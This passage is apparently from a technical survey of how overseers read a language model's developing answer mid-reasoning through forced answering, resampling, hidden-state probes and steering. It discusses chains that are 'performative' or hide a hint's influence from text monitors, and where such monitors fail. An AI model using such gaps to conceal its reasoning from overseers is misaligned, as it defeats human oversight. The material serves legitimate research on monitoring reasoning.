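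Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that leave the top answer in place. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure based on the same test. If a is the answer, the measure for step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the whole chain and 0.3 when the text stops just before step i, then sᵢ = log 3, or about 1.1. A value near zero means the earlier steps already determine the answer. The measure covers step i and everything after it, so it can't isolate the contribution of any single step.

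### A boundary part-way through the chain

Current reasoning models write much longer chains, and the answer may stabilise long before the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where the answer stabilises in three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it). They used competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They compared each forced answer with the model's final answer, whether or not that final answer was correct.

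They kept only chains that made a clear difference, dropping any where the model already answered correctly without a chain or where the full chain raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They measured confidence from the first token of the answer, so they also dropped chains in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final one. This affected about 9% of chains on average, but 57% of Gemma's chains on AIME.

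They sorted the remaining steps into three stages of answer formation. The stage depends on pᵢ, the model's confidence in its forced answer after step i, and on a threshold halfway between its confidence with no working and with all of it:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

If confidence is 0.2 with no chain of thought and 0.9 after the full chain, τ is 0.55. The last column shows possible readings from a chain like this whose final answer is 18.

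| Stage | Confidence | Forced answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-guess | τ or below | Any | 12, at 0.30 |
| Mid-guess | Above τ | Differs from the final answer | 15, at 0.70 |
| Final-guess | Above τ | Matches the final answer | 18, at 0.85 |

Scalena and colleagues define the *commitment boundary* as the step with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. In 3,119 chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. At most steps, confidence was close to its level either before any reasoning or after the full chain. Before the boundary, the model often made one or more mid-guesses that it later revised. After it, mid-guesses almost disappeared, and confidence stayed above τ in every chain.

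The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The boundary is hard to spot from the wording, because sentences that open with "wait" or "but" are about as common after it as before. Scalena and colleagues call the later text *epiphenomenal* because it appears not to affect the answer. They caution that it may have uses that forced answering can't detect, such as supporting later turns of a conversation.

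They also tested the boundary by changing a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains by up to 5 in either direction, then forcing the model to answer again. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Numbers up to the boundary changed, later text deleted | Numbers after the boundary changed, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
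| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven, because the model lost all the later text in one condition and kept all the earlier text in the other. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and leave the rest of the chain in place. The text after the boundary does affect the model's answers, since 28% of them changed when half of the later numbers were wrong.

### Probes that locate the boundary

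Finding the boundary by forced answering requires an extra answer for every sentence. It also requires the finished chain, since a larger rise could always come later. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes on MATH-500 to predict each sentence's stage from the model's hidden states at that sentence's last token and at the ends of recent sentences. They treated two final-guess predictions in a row as a sign that the model had passed the boundary.

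| Model | Boundary detected, MATH-500 | Boundary detected, other tasks | Fired too early, other tasks | Tokens saved by stopping, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 69–97% | 3–20% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 78–98% | 0–21% | 48% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62% | 98–99% | 0% | 55% |

An appendix gives 95% for the best Gemma probe on MATH-500, so the 62% may be an error or come from a different set-up. The probes hit the exact sentence in only 4–27% of MATH-500 chains. The Qwen probe almost never fired early on that task but still saved 48% of the tokens in a typical chain, which suggests that Qwen's boundary usually falls around the midpoint or earlier.

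Stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time its current guess was predicted to be final saved 39% of its tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of its full accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) also stops models early and reports that, in a manual check, the shortened reasoning still mostly supported the answer.

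### How the method shapes the result

The filters keep only chains whose confidence climbs by at least 0.5, so every chain that passes must have a largest rise, and finding a boundary is guaranteed. The sharpness of that boundary could still be a discovery. If the climb were divided randomly among 20 steps, the largest rise would typically be only about 1.3 times the second largest, much less than 4.6.

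However, measuring in probabilities can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each of three sentences multiplies the odds of the final answer by 50, so that its probability rises from 0.3% to 12%, then to 88% and 99.7%. The middle sentence raises the probability six times as much as either of the others, although all three add the same amount of evidence. Plotting the log odds would show whether this explains some of the boundaries.

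The filters also restrict what the result covers. They remove questions the model can answer immediately, where the boundary would be at the start, and chains that never made the model confident, where there may be no boundary. The stated rule should also remove most chains that end in a confident wrong answer, and an overseer would especially want to understand those chains.

The paper also defines confidence inconsistently. Its main text uses the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's definition, the largest rise in confidence could be for a wrong intermediate answer. The answer stays stable after the boundary, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

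### When the model copies an answer from the text

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), published a month earlier, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Garcia stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their own reasoning on 200 grade-school math problems.

| Model | No working | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 56% |
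| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 49% |

Garcia found that only 3.5% and 4.1% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step. This is compatible with a commitment boundary, because an answer that is missing after one step can still be settled by the midpoint. Garcia measured whether the forced answer was correct, not how much text the models wrote after it stabilised. Small models also have little chance of guessing the result of a calculation they haven't done, whereas Lanham and colleagues' much larger model could often pick the right option straight away.

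Garcia's main finding is that corrupting a finished chain can mostly test where the answer is written, rather than which reasoning steps matter. Solutions in the grade-school benchmark usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept the rest of the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76.

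Garcia then gave models correct working that ended in a line stating a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 63% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 100%, Qwen3-14B 48% and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. In another version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was placed at the end of the working, but 2% of the time when it was placed in a header before the question.

Forced answering can have the same problem. If a model writes "that would give 15, but I should check" and the overseer interrupts it there, it may just repeat the 15. If the boundary sentence is the first to state the final answer, confidence may jump because the model now has something to copy. Repeated statements of the answer after the boundary could also explain part of the number-corruption result, since changing one number in five would leave many copies intact. Qwen3-14B is one of the models in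 the boundary study, so this is a real possibility, although Garcia's results suggest that copying matters less in larger models. An overseer could check for copying by deleting every statement of a candidate answer before forcing a new one.

### Letting the chain continue

*Resampling* lets the reasoning finish. The overseer keeps the text up to step i, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often each final answer occurs. These frequencies estimate the forecast of the final answer.

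In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers at every token. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations from every next token with a probability of at least 5%, and weighted the results by that token's probability. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date. The correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. By the end the model was almost certain of this answer, and its final confidence did not show that the outcome had depended on one word. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a letter-joining task, 43% on general-knowledge questions,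 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle.

Some apparent changes are only sampling noise. If an answer's true probability is 50%, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so neighbouring estimates often differ by 15 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that with samples this large, the forecast in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is smooth almost everywhere and changes sharply in only a few places.

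They also fitted a statistical model that smooths small samples between these points. In one setting, the model made 30 continuations about as informative as 100, but it worked slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks. Resampling only every 16 tokens saved computation but largely missed the forks. An overseer looking for a sudden change of direction therefore has to sample densely around it without already knowing where it is.

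### Twenty bits or nineteen

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared forced answering with resampling on 20 chains that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. Forced answers changed most at sentences that carried out calculations. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step, because these often determined which calculations followed.

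In one chain, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first arrived at 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal. It later obtained 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13 that did not appear with forced answering.

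The figures below are invented, but they follow the course of this chain.

| Last sentence in the text | Forced probability of 19 | Continuations ending in 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12: decides to recheck 20 | 5% | 40 of 100 |
| 13: starts converting to decimal | 5% | 85 of 100 |
| 33: obtains 419,430 | 30% | 92 of 100 |
| 41: works out 19 bits | 95% | 97 of 100 |

Forced answering shows the model committing to 19 at around sentence 41. Resampling shows that the outcome is largely settled at sentence 13, when the model has chosen a method that will expose the error but hasn't yet used it. An overseer who stops the model at sentence 13 and uses its answer will get 20, but would probably get 19 by letting it run.

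The disagreement tends to be smaller when the forced answer is already correct. Zhou and colleagues found that, in such cases, all four fresh continuations usually ended with the same answer. The 20 in this example is a confident guess made partway through the reasoning, and forced answering alone cannot distinguish it from a final answer.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, though. The chains in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If half a chain remains on average, sampling 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 30 million tokens per chain. Forcing an answer takes only a few tokens at each sentence.

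### Gradual influence and edited text

Resampling doesn't always reveal a decisive sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first *i* sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times.

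The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the researchers copied more of the chain. No single sentence accounted for most of the effect. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so part of the bias may have come from checking its work less. The researchers selected these chains for a hidden bias, and ordinary reasoning may be less gradual. Still, an overseer who looked only for a large jump would miss this kind of influence.

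Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of deleting a sentence can understate its importance, because the model often writes something similar later. They resampled until the content stayed out of the chain, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's *resilience*. In decision-making tasks, inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other chains usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the intended meaning had larger and more consistent effects when the model produced them itself at that point.

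This is a reason to be careful with any test that inserts text the model didn't write, including corrupted numbers. The same caution applies to forced answering, since the model didn't choose to end its reasoning there. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase they add may push a model to commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

### When an interruption changes the reasoning

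The wording of the interruption also affects the answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* compares two ways of stopping a model at points from 10% to 90% of the way through its reasoning. One only closes the reasoning, while the other also begins the final answer in a fixed format. After an early stop on hard problems, models sometimes wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual because they continued reasoning in the answer. In mathematics, the fixed format made these answers shorter but less accurate. In programming, it had little effect because the models continued their reasoning in code comments.

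An overseer who wants to read the model's present state should therefore use the stricter method, or record how much the model writes before it answers. Later interruptions didn't always give better answers. On programming problems, Magistral-Small-1.2 did slightly better when interrupted late than when left to finish.

Asking a model to hurry differs from cutting off its chain of thought, because the model can continue reasoning. Accuracy fell little on easy problems. On harder ones, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer (*panic*, in the study's terms), and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Because the overseer's request changed how the model reasoned, the answer was poor evidence of what the model would have concluded on its own.

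A model can also fail to use new information that arrives while it is reasoning. When users corrected the problem late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%, often because the model treated the correction as doubtful and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified the update came from the user, removed the loss on easier mathematics but not on harder problems.

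### Training for good answers at any budget

Most of these problems arise in models trained to answer after they finish reasoning. Developers can also train models to handle interruptions, as in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* proposes training on simulated interruptions and updates, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for panic, excessive doubt and reasoning that continues inside the answer.

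Such training can change the chain of thought as well as the interrupted answer. As a hypothetical example, a model could work on the same problems in two ways, with its accuracy measured at four possible stopping points.

| Way of working | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first, then answer | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Answer first, then check | 60% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 72.5% |

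Rewarding only the final answer favours exploring first, while averaging the reward over all four stopping points favours answering first, even though answering first lowers final accuracy by 5 points. The forced answers of a model trained on the averaged reward will look settled earlier, partly because the reward encouraged it to answer sooner.

When an ordinary model gives a poor forced answer, it may not have worked out enough yet, or it may be bad at answering from unfinished work. Training a model for interruptions makes the second explanation less likely. But the model could also learn to give a safe provisional answer whenever someone stops it, even when its reasoning is heading toward a different one. Its forced answers would then be more accurate without being better predictions of its final answers. An overseer who had measured how often forced answers match the answers the model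 gives when allowed to continue would need to measure this again after the training.

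## Probing hidden states during a chain of thought

A probe reads only hidden states that the model produces anyway, so it does not affect the run, whereas forcing an answer interrupts the model and can affect the answer. A probe can also give a reading at every token with very little extra computation, but a successful reading is harder to interpret than a forced answer.

### Three readers of the same chain

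In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with forced answering and with a second language model that read only the text. They studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test.

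Each reader received the chain of thought up to some point and had to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed not to solve the question itself and could return "N/A" if the text showed no leaning toward any option.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the hidden state at a single token, averaged only 31.9% accuracy across all positions in R1's MMLU-Redux chains, compared with about 25% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token reliably holds the answer. The model may update its answer at a few tokens, while the hidden states at most other tokens contain little information about it.

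They therefore used an *attention probe*, which looks back over the whole chain so far. In its simplest form, it computes

pooled state = Σ aₜhₜ, where the weights aₜ = softmax(q · hₜ).

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t. The researchers trained the vector q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and a linear classifier that turns the pooled state into four probabilities. They trained on chains cut at random lengths so that the probe would work at any point in a chain. The best layer's probe averaged 88.0%.

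If a probe uses hidden states from earlier in the text, its output may not reflect the model's current belief. A probe that predicts option B from the hidden states at the end of the question can keep predicting B from those same states throughout the chain. The model can still use those states too, but the probe doesn't show whether it does.

The researchers also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that their main probe reads answers rather than computing them. This is weak evidence, because even a very powerful probe could learn nothing from random labels that would help it on new questions. The main probe's simplicity is better evidence for their claim.

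### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the chain, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a chain of thought *performative* when the model is already strongly confident in its answer internally but keeps writing without revealing that confidence.

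To measure performativity, the researchers plotted each reader's accuracy against position in the chain, smoothed the curves, and measured their slopes in each 5% of the chain. The score is the average difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 85% to 95% over the chain and the monitor's from 35% to 90%, the slopes would be 0.10 and 0.55, and the score would be 0.45. The researchers also calculated the score with forced answers in place of the probe.

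| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score compares only how fast the readers improve, so a monitor that stayed 30 points behind the probe from beginning to end would score zero. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the text and the hidden states became informative at about the same rate, not that the text revealed everything. For GPT-OSS, the score on hard questions is still more than half the score on easy ones, so the contrast is much weaker. The monitor was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and one instructed to guess earlier might have narrowed the early gap.

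Two of R1's chains show the difference. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe favoured option B with more than 90% confidence throughout. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first favoured the answer that follows Python 2 syntax, with confidence reaching 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. An overseer who stopped the chain at the 90% reading, assuming the rest was theatre, would have prevented the correction.

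The gap between probe and monitor was narrower in smaller models, probably because they found the same questions harder. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain while the probe's predictions improved. The probe could read the final answer at points in those chains where the model, if stopped, would often have given a different one.

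Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also found that early readings depend on the task. They applied a probe that reads one token at a time but includes a nonlinear step to 12 tasks. In one, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the total is odd or even. The probe's probability for the right answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, the probe picked up a rough signal early, which the researchers attribute to pattern-matching rather than a worked-out plan.

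### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues found that the probe for R1 was well *calibrated*, meaning that when it gave an option a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. This held on GPQA-Diamond too, even though they had trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux. A calibrated probe gives the overseer a forecast of the final answer without resampling, which takes far more compute. The probe for GPT-OSS was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so an overseer has to check calibration on the kind of question the model is answering.

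They then stopped each chain as soon as the probe's confidence in any option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. A 95% threshold saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. An 80% threshold saved 50% of its tokens on GPQA-Diamond and also kept 97% of its accuracy.

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives different savings from the body, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A lower threshold could explain the higher figure on MMLU-Redux, but not the GPQA-Diamond figure, because the body reports a saving of 50%, which is above the abstract's maximum.

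### When the text changes its mind

Boppana and colleagues found evidence that suggests phrases like "wait, let me reconsider" are signs of doubt. They had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These turns were about half as frequent in chains where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout as in the others. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 chains met that threshold, and they contained 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

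The abstract's claim that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts is too strong, because confident chains contained them about half as often as other chains. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern without any link between the words and the hidden states, since hard questions tend to produce both more doubt in the text and less confidence in the probe.

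If the turns expressed changes of mind, they should occur near shifts in the probe's predictions. The researchers looked for a 20% change in the leading option's probability between consecutive steps and for a turn within ten steps of it. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern on MMLU-Redux and the reverse on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the window or the threshold for a shift changed the results substantially. The turns may still be related to uncertainty over the chain as a whole, but an overseer can't use them to tell when a model changed its answer.

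### A probe that reads the next name

A chain of thought mentions many candidates that the model will reject. Just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe trained on final answers can succeed by detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the final answer from the next word by choosing points where they differ.

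Suppose a puzzle has five suspects, the right answer is Cleo, and the model is about to write "Ben" in the sentence "It can't be Ben". Han and colleagues would take the hidden state at the token just before "Ben". They would train two small probes of the same design on such states, one to predict the next suspect mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

The experiment used synthetic puzzles and Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 98.7% of them. It included only the 353 correct chains in which a wrong candidate appeared before the right one, and used the first mention of a wrong candidate in each. Accuracy was 0.966 for the probe for the next mention and 0.221 for the probe for the final answer.

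The two probes need different *nulls*, the accuracy each would reach without any useful information. With five candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds one time in five. The next mention is always a wrong candidate at these points, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right one would succeed one time in four. The number of candidates varied, and the nulls averaged 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next mention. Probe accuracy was 0.73 above the null for the next mention but only 0.035 above it for the final answer, which is less than two standard errors. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with accuracies of 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer.

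The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell to 0.389 two tokens after the mention.

The low reading could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added the model's own representation of the right candidate to each hidden state and refitted the probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the full signal, 0.317 with a tenth of it, and 0.249 with about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with no added signal. The probe can therefore detect quite a faint answer, at least in the form they planted. The hidden states might still contain the answer in a fainter or different form, so the test doesn't show that it was absent.

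They also replaced the hidden state before one wrong name with the state before another. In this exploratory test, the model wrote the second name in 70.0% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The model used the state to produce the next name, but the state had little visible influence on the final answer. The researchers had not decided in advance how small an influence would count as none.

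### The case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues then found the opposite result in another setting. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used attention probes like the one in *Reasoning Theater* to predict either the model's final answer or the next option it would mention. They tested the probes at points where the two differed. Over 467 questions, the final-answer probe beat guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-mention probe beat it by 23.0.

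The probe also predicted the final answer before the chain had referred to any option letter, with accuracy 40.2 points above the same guess. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This result is much better evidence than a random-label control that such a probe does not compute the answer itself.

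The two settings differ in model, task, positions and probe, so nobody knows which difference reverses the result. Han and colleagues tried to test each of two models on each of two tasks, but on the synthetic puzzles the probes for the next mention failed to train properly. They published no accuracies for those combinations, since a probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information is missing.

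The early readings from R1 are closer to the second setting, since the options are lettered and the probe has access to the whole chain. The "New World Order" chain counts against the simplest version of the objection. R1 went through all four options three times while the probe kept predicting B, but a probe for the next mention would have changed its prediction as R1 moved between options. Boppana and colleagues did not fit a probe for the next mention, so the confound could still explain some of their readings.

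Another test by Han and colleagues suggests where the early reading comes from. They limited a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to the most recent 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model used the whole chain and averaged 64.5% over all positions. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap would make sense if the early answer is encoded mainly in older tokens, perhaps in the question itself.

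### Carries that a probe can find and nobody can change

Addition has intermediate results that should affect the answer. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so the carry into the tens column is 1 and the answer is 85. A model that used a carry of 0 would get 75. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for these carries in successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from its first stage of fine-tuning to the finished model.

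At the end of the prompt, linear probes correctly identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the earliest version and 74% in the latest. Always guessing the more common value would be right 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes' accuracy was 57% and 61%, little or no better than guessing. Similar probes could not predict the digits of the answer at either point.

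Dalton tried to switch the carry inside the network, which should change one digit of the answer in a predictable way. Moving the hidden state along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it in random directions. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of the state to swap between two problems. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of test cases for the earliest version and 12.5% for the latest, even though it swapped about half of the state. Copying eight tokens' states from a problem with the opposite carry did not produce the full predicted answer in any of 64 cases. The model could still be using the carry but spreading it over more tokens and layers than these methods changed.

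Interfering with the written working had much larger effects. When Dalton stopped the finished model from attending to the two statements that established and applied a carry, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding two random statements lowered it only to 78.6%. Hiding the carry statements also changed other digits, so the damage went beyond the carry. In another test, Dalton gave the earliest version and the finished model wrong working for ten problems that both could answer correctly without any working. The earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten, and the finished model did so on seven.

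Dalton also forced answers at natural breaks in the working. The models could often give the right sum before any working, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted a run as settled at a break if the forced answer was correct there and at every later break. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of runs had settled, whichever version wrote the working and whichever version answered. At 80% of the way through, the highest figure was 44.4%.

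Dalton concludes that being able to decode an answer early does not show that the model has committed to it, and explicitly applies this to *Reasoning Theater*. Forced answering may itself be partly why the answers settled late. A model stopped partway through adding a column of numbers may give a subtotal, as the model in the shop example did when it gave $100. Dalton's count also excludes runs that settled on a wrong answer. Still, the models' forced answers were unstable through most of the working, regardless of what a probe could have decoded at the time.

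### Decoded, preferred and used

These studies bear on three of the readings from the shop example. A probe tests whether an answer can be decoded from the hidden state, forced answering tests whether the model would give that answer now, and an intervention on the hidden state tests whether the model is using the answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran all three kinds of test on five small models that had no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe predicted their final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The exception was a logic task, where the models needed their reasoning most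 and the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed their answers at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. To test whether the models used the information the probe detected, the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states as the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding random directions of the same size. The reasoning sometimes changed to justify the answer the model was being pushed towards. In one case, a model called Lionel Messi a basketball player.

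The intervention continued while the model wrote its answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted partly on the answer tokens directly, without changing any earlier decision. On the anachronism task, a probe could predict the early answers almost perfectly, yet a misleading chain of thought changed 52–78% of the correct ones.

The evidence is less clear for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could decode the answer to the anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9, but steering had almost no effect on the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success when they studied whether two reasoning models would call a software tool or reply without one. Before any reasoning, a probe predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9. The probe became less accurate early in the chain but was almost perfect by the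 end.

At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100. This steering also continued while the model was writing, so the results are ambiguous in the same way as those of Cox and colleagues.

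| What the researchers read | Can a probe decode it? | Would the model give it now? | Is the model using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's answer early in easy questions (Boppana and colleagues) | Yes | Usually | Not tested |
| Final answer just before a wrong name (Han and colleagues) | Barely, if at all | Not tested | Not established |
| Next name at the same point (Han and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, as its next mention | Yes, in an exploratory swap |
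| Carry in an addition (Dalton) | Yes, before the working | Not applicable | Not established |
| Yes-or-no answer before reasoning, small models (Cox and colleagues) | Yes, on most tasks | Usually | Probably, with the doubt about timing |
| Anachronism answer before reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B (Cox and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Steering had almost no effect |
| Tool call before reasoning (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Probably, with the same doubt |

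In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave a model the same grade-school mathematics problem twice, once asking for reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then copied one hidden state from the reasoning run into the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. LLaMA 3.1 8B got only 8.7% of the problems right when it answered directly. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led it to the right answer, and these included nearly all the problems where its own reasoning had gone wrong.

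The researchers reached 99.5% by trying every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which is more than 2,000 attempts for a chain of 150 tokens. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still worked. The model could also write out new reasoning after receiving a copied state, so some states may have prompted it to start reasoning without containing the solution. This would fit their finding that states from verbs and from names of people or things worked more often than states from most kinds of number. In the chains that had gone wrong, the successful states were sparse and irregular, and an overseer who did not already know the answer could not have picked them out.

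## Looped models that refine a hidden state before answering

A *looped model* applies the same block of layers to its hidden state several times before it chooses a token, much as the Sokoban network did before each move. This lets it do extra reasoning without generating any text. In many of these models, an overseer can read an answer after every pass. The answer may stop changing long before the hidden state does, or it may still change when the hidden state has almost stopped changing.

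### One block, many passes

We can write the update as

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x),

where x is the input, z(t) is the hidden state after t passes, and f is the repeated block. A *fixed point* is a state z* that the block leaves unchanged, so f(z*, x) = z*. A model that reaches one exactly will keep giving the same answer however long it runs.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and make four passes. After each pass, the model's ordinary output step can turn the state into probabilities for the next token. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, repeats a block of four layers and was trained with an average of 32 passes. Ouro receives the prompt only at the start, so later passes have only what the state retains. Huginn starts from a random state and receives the prompt at every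 pass.

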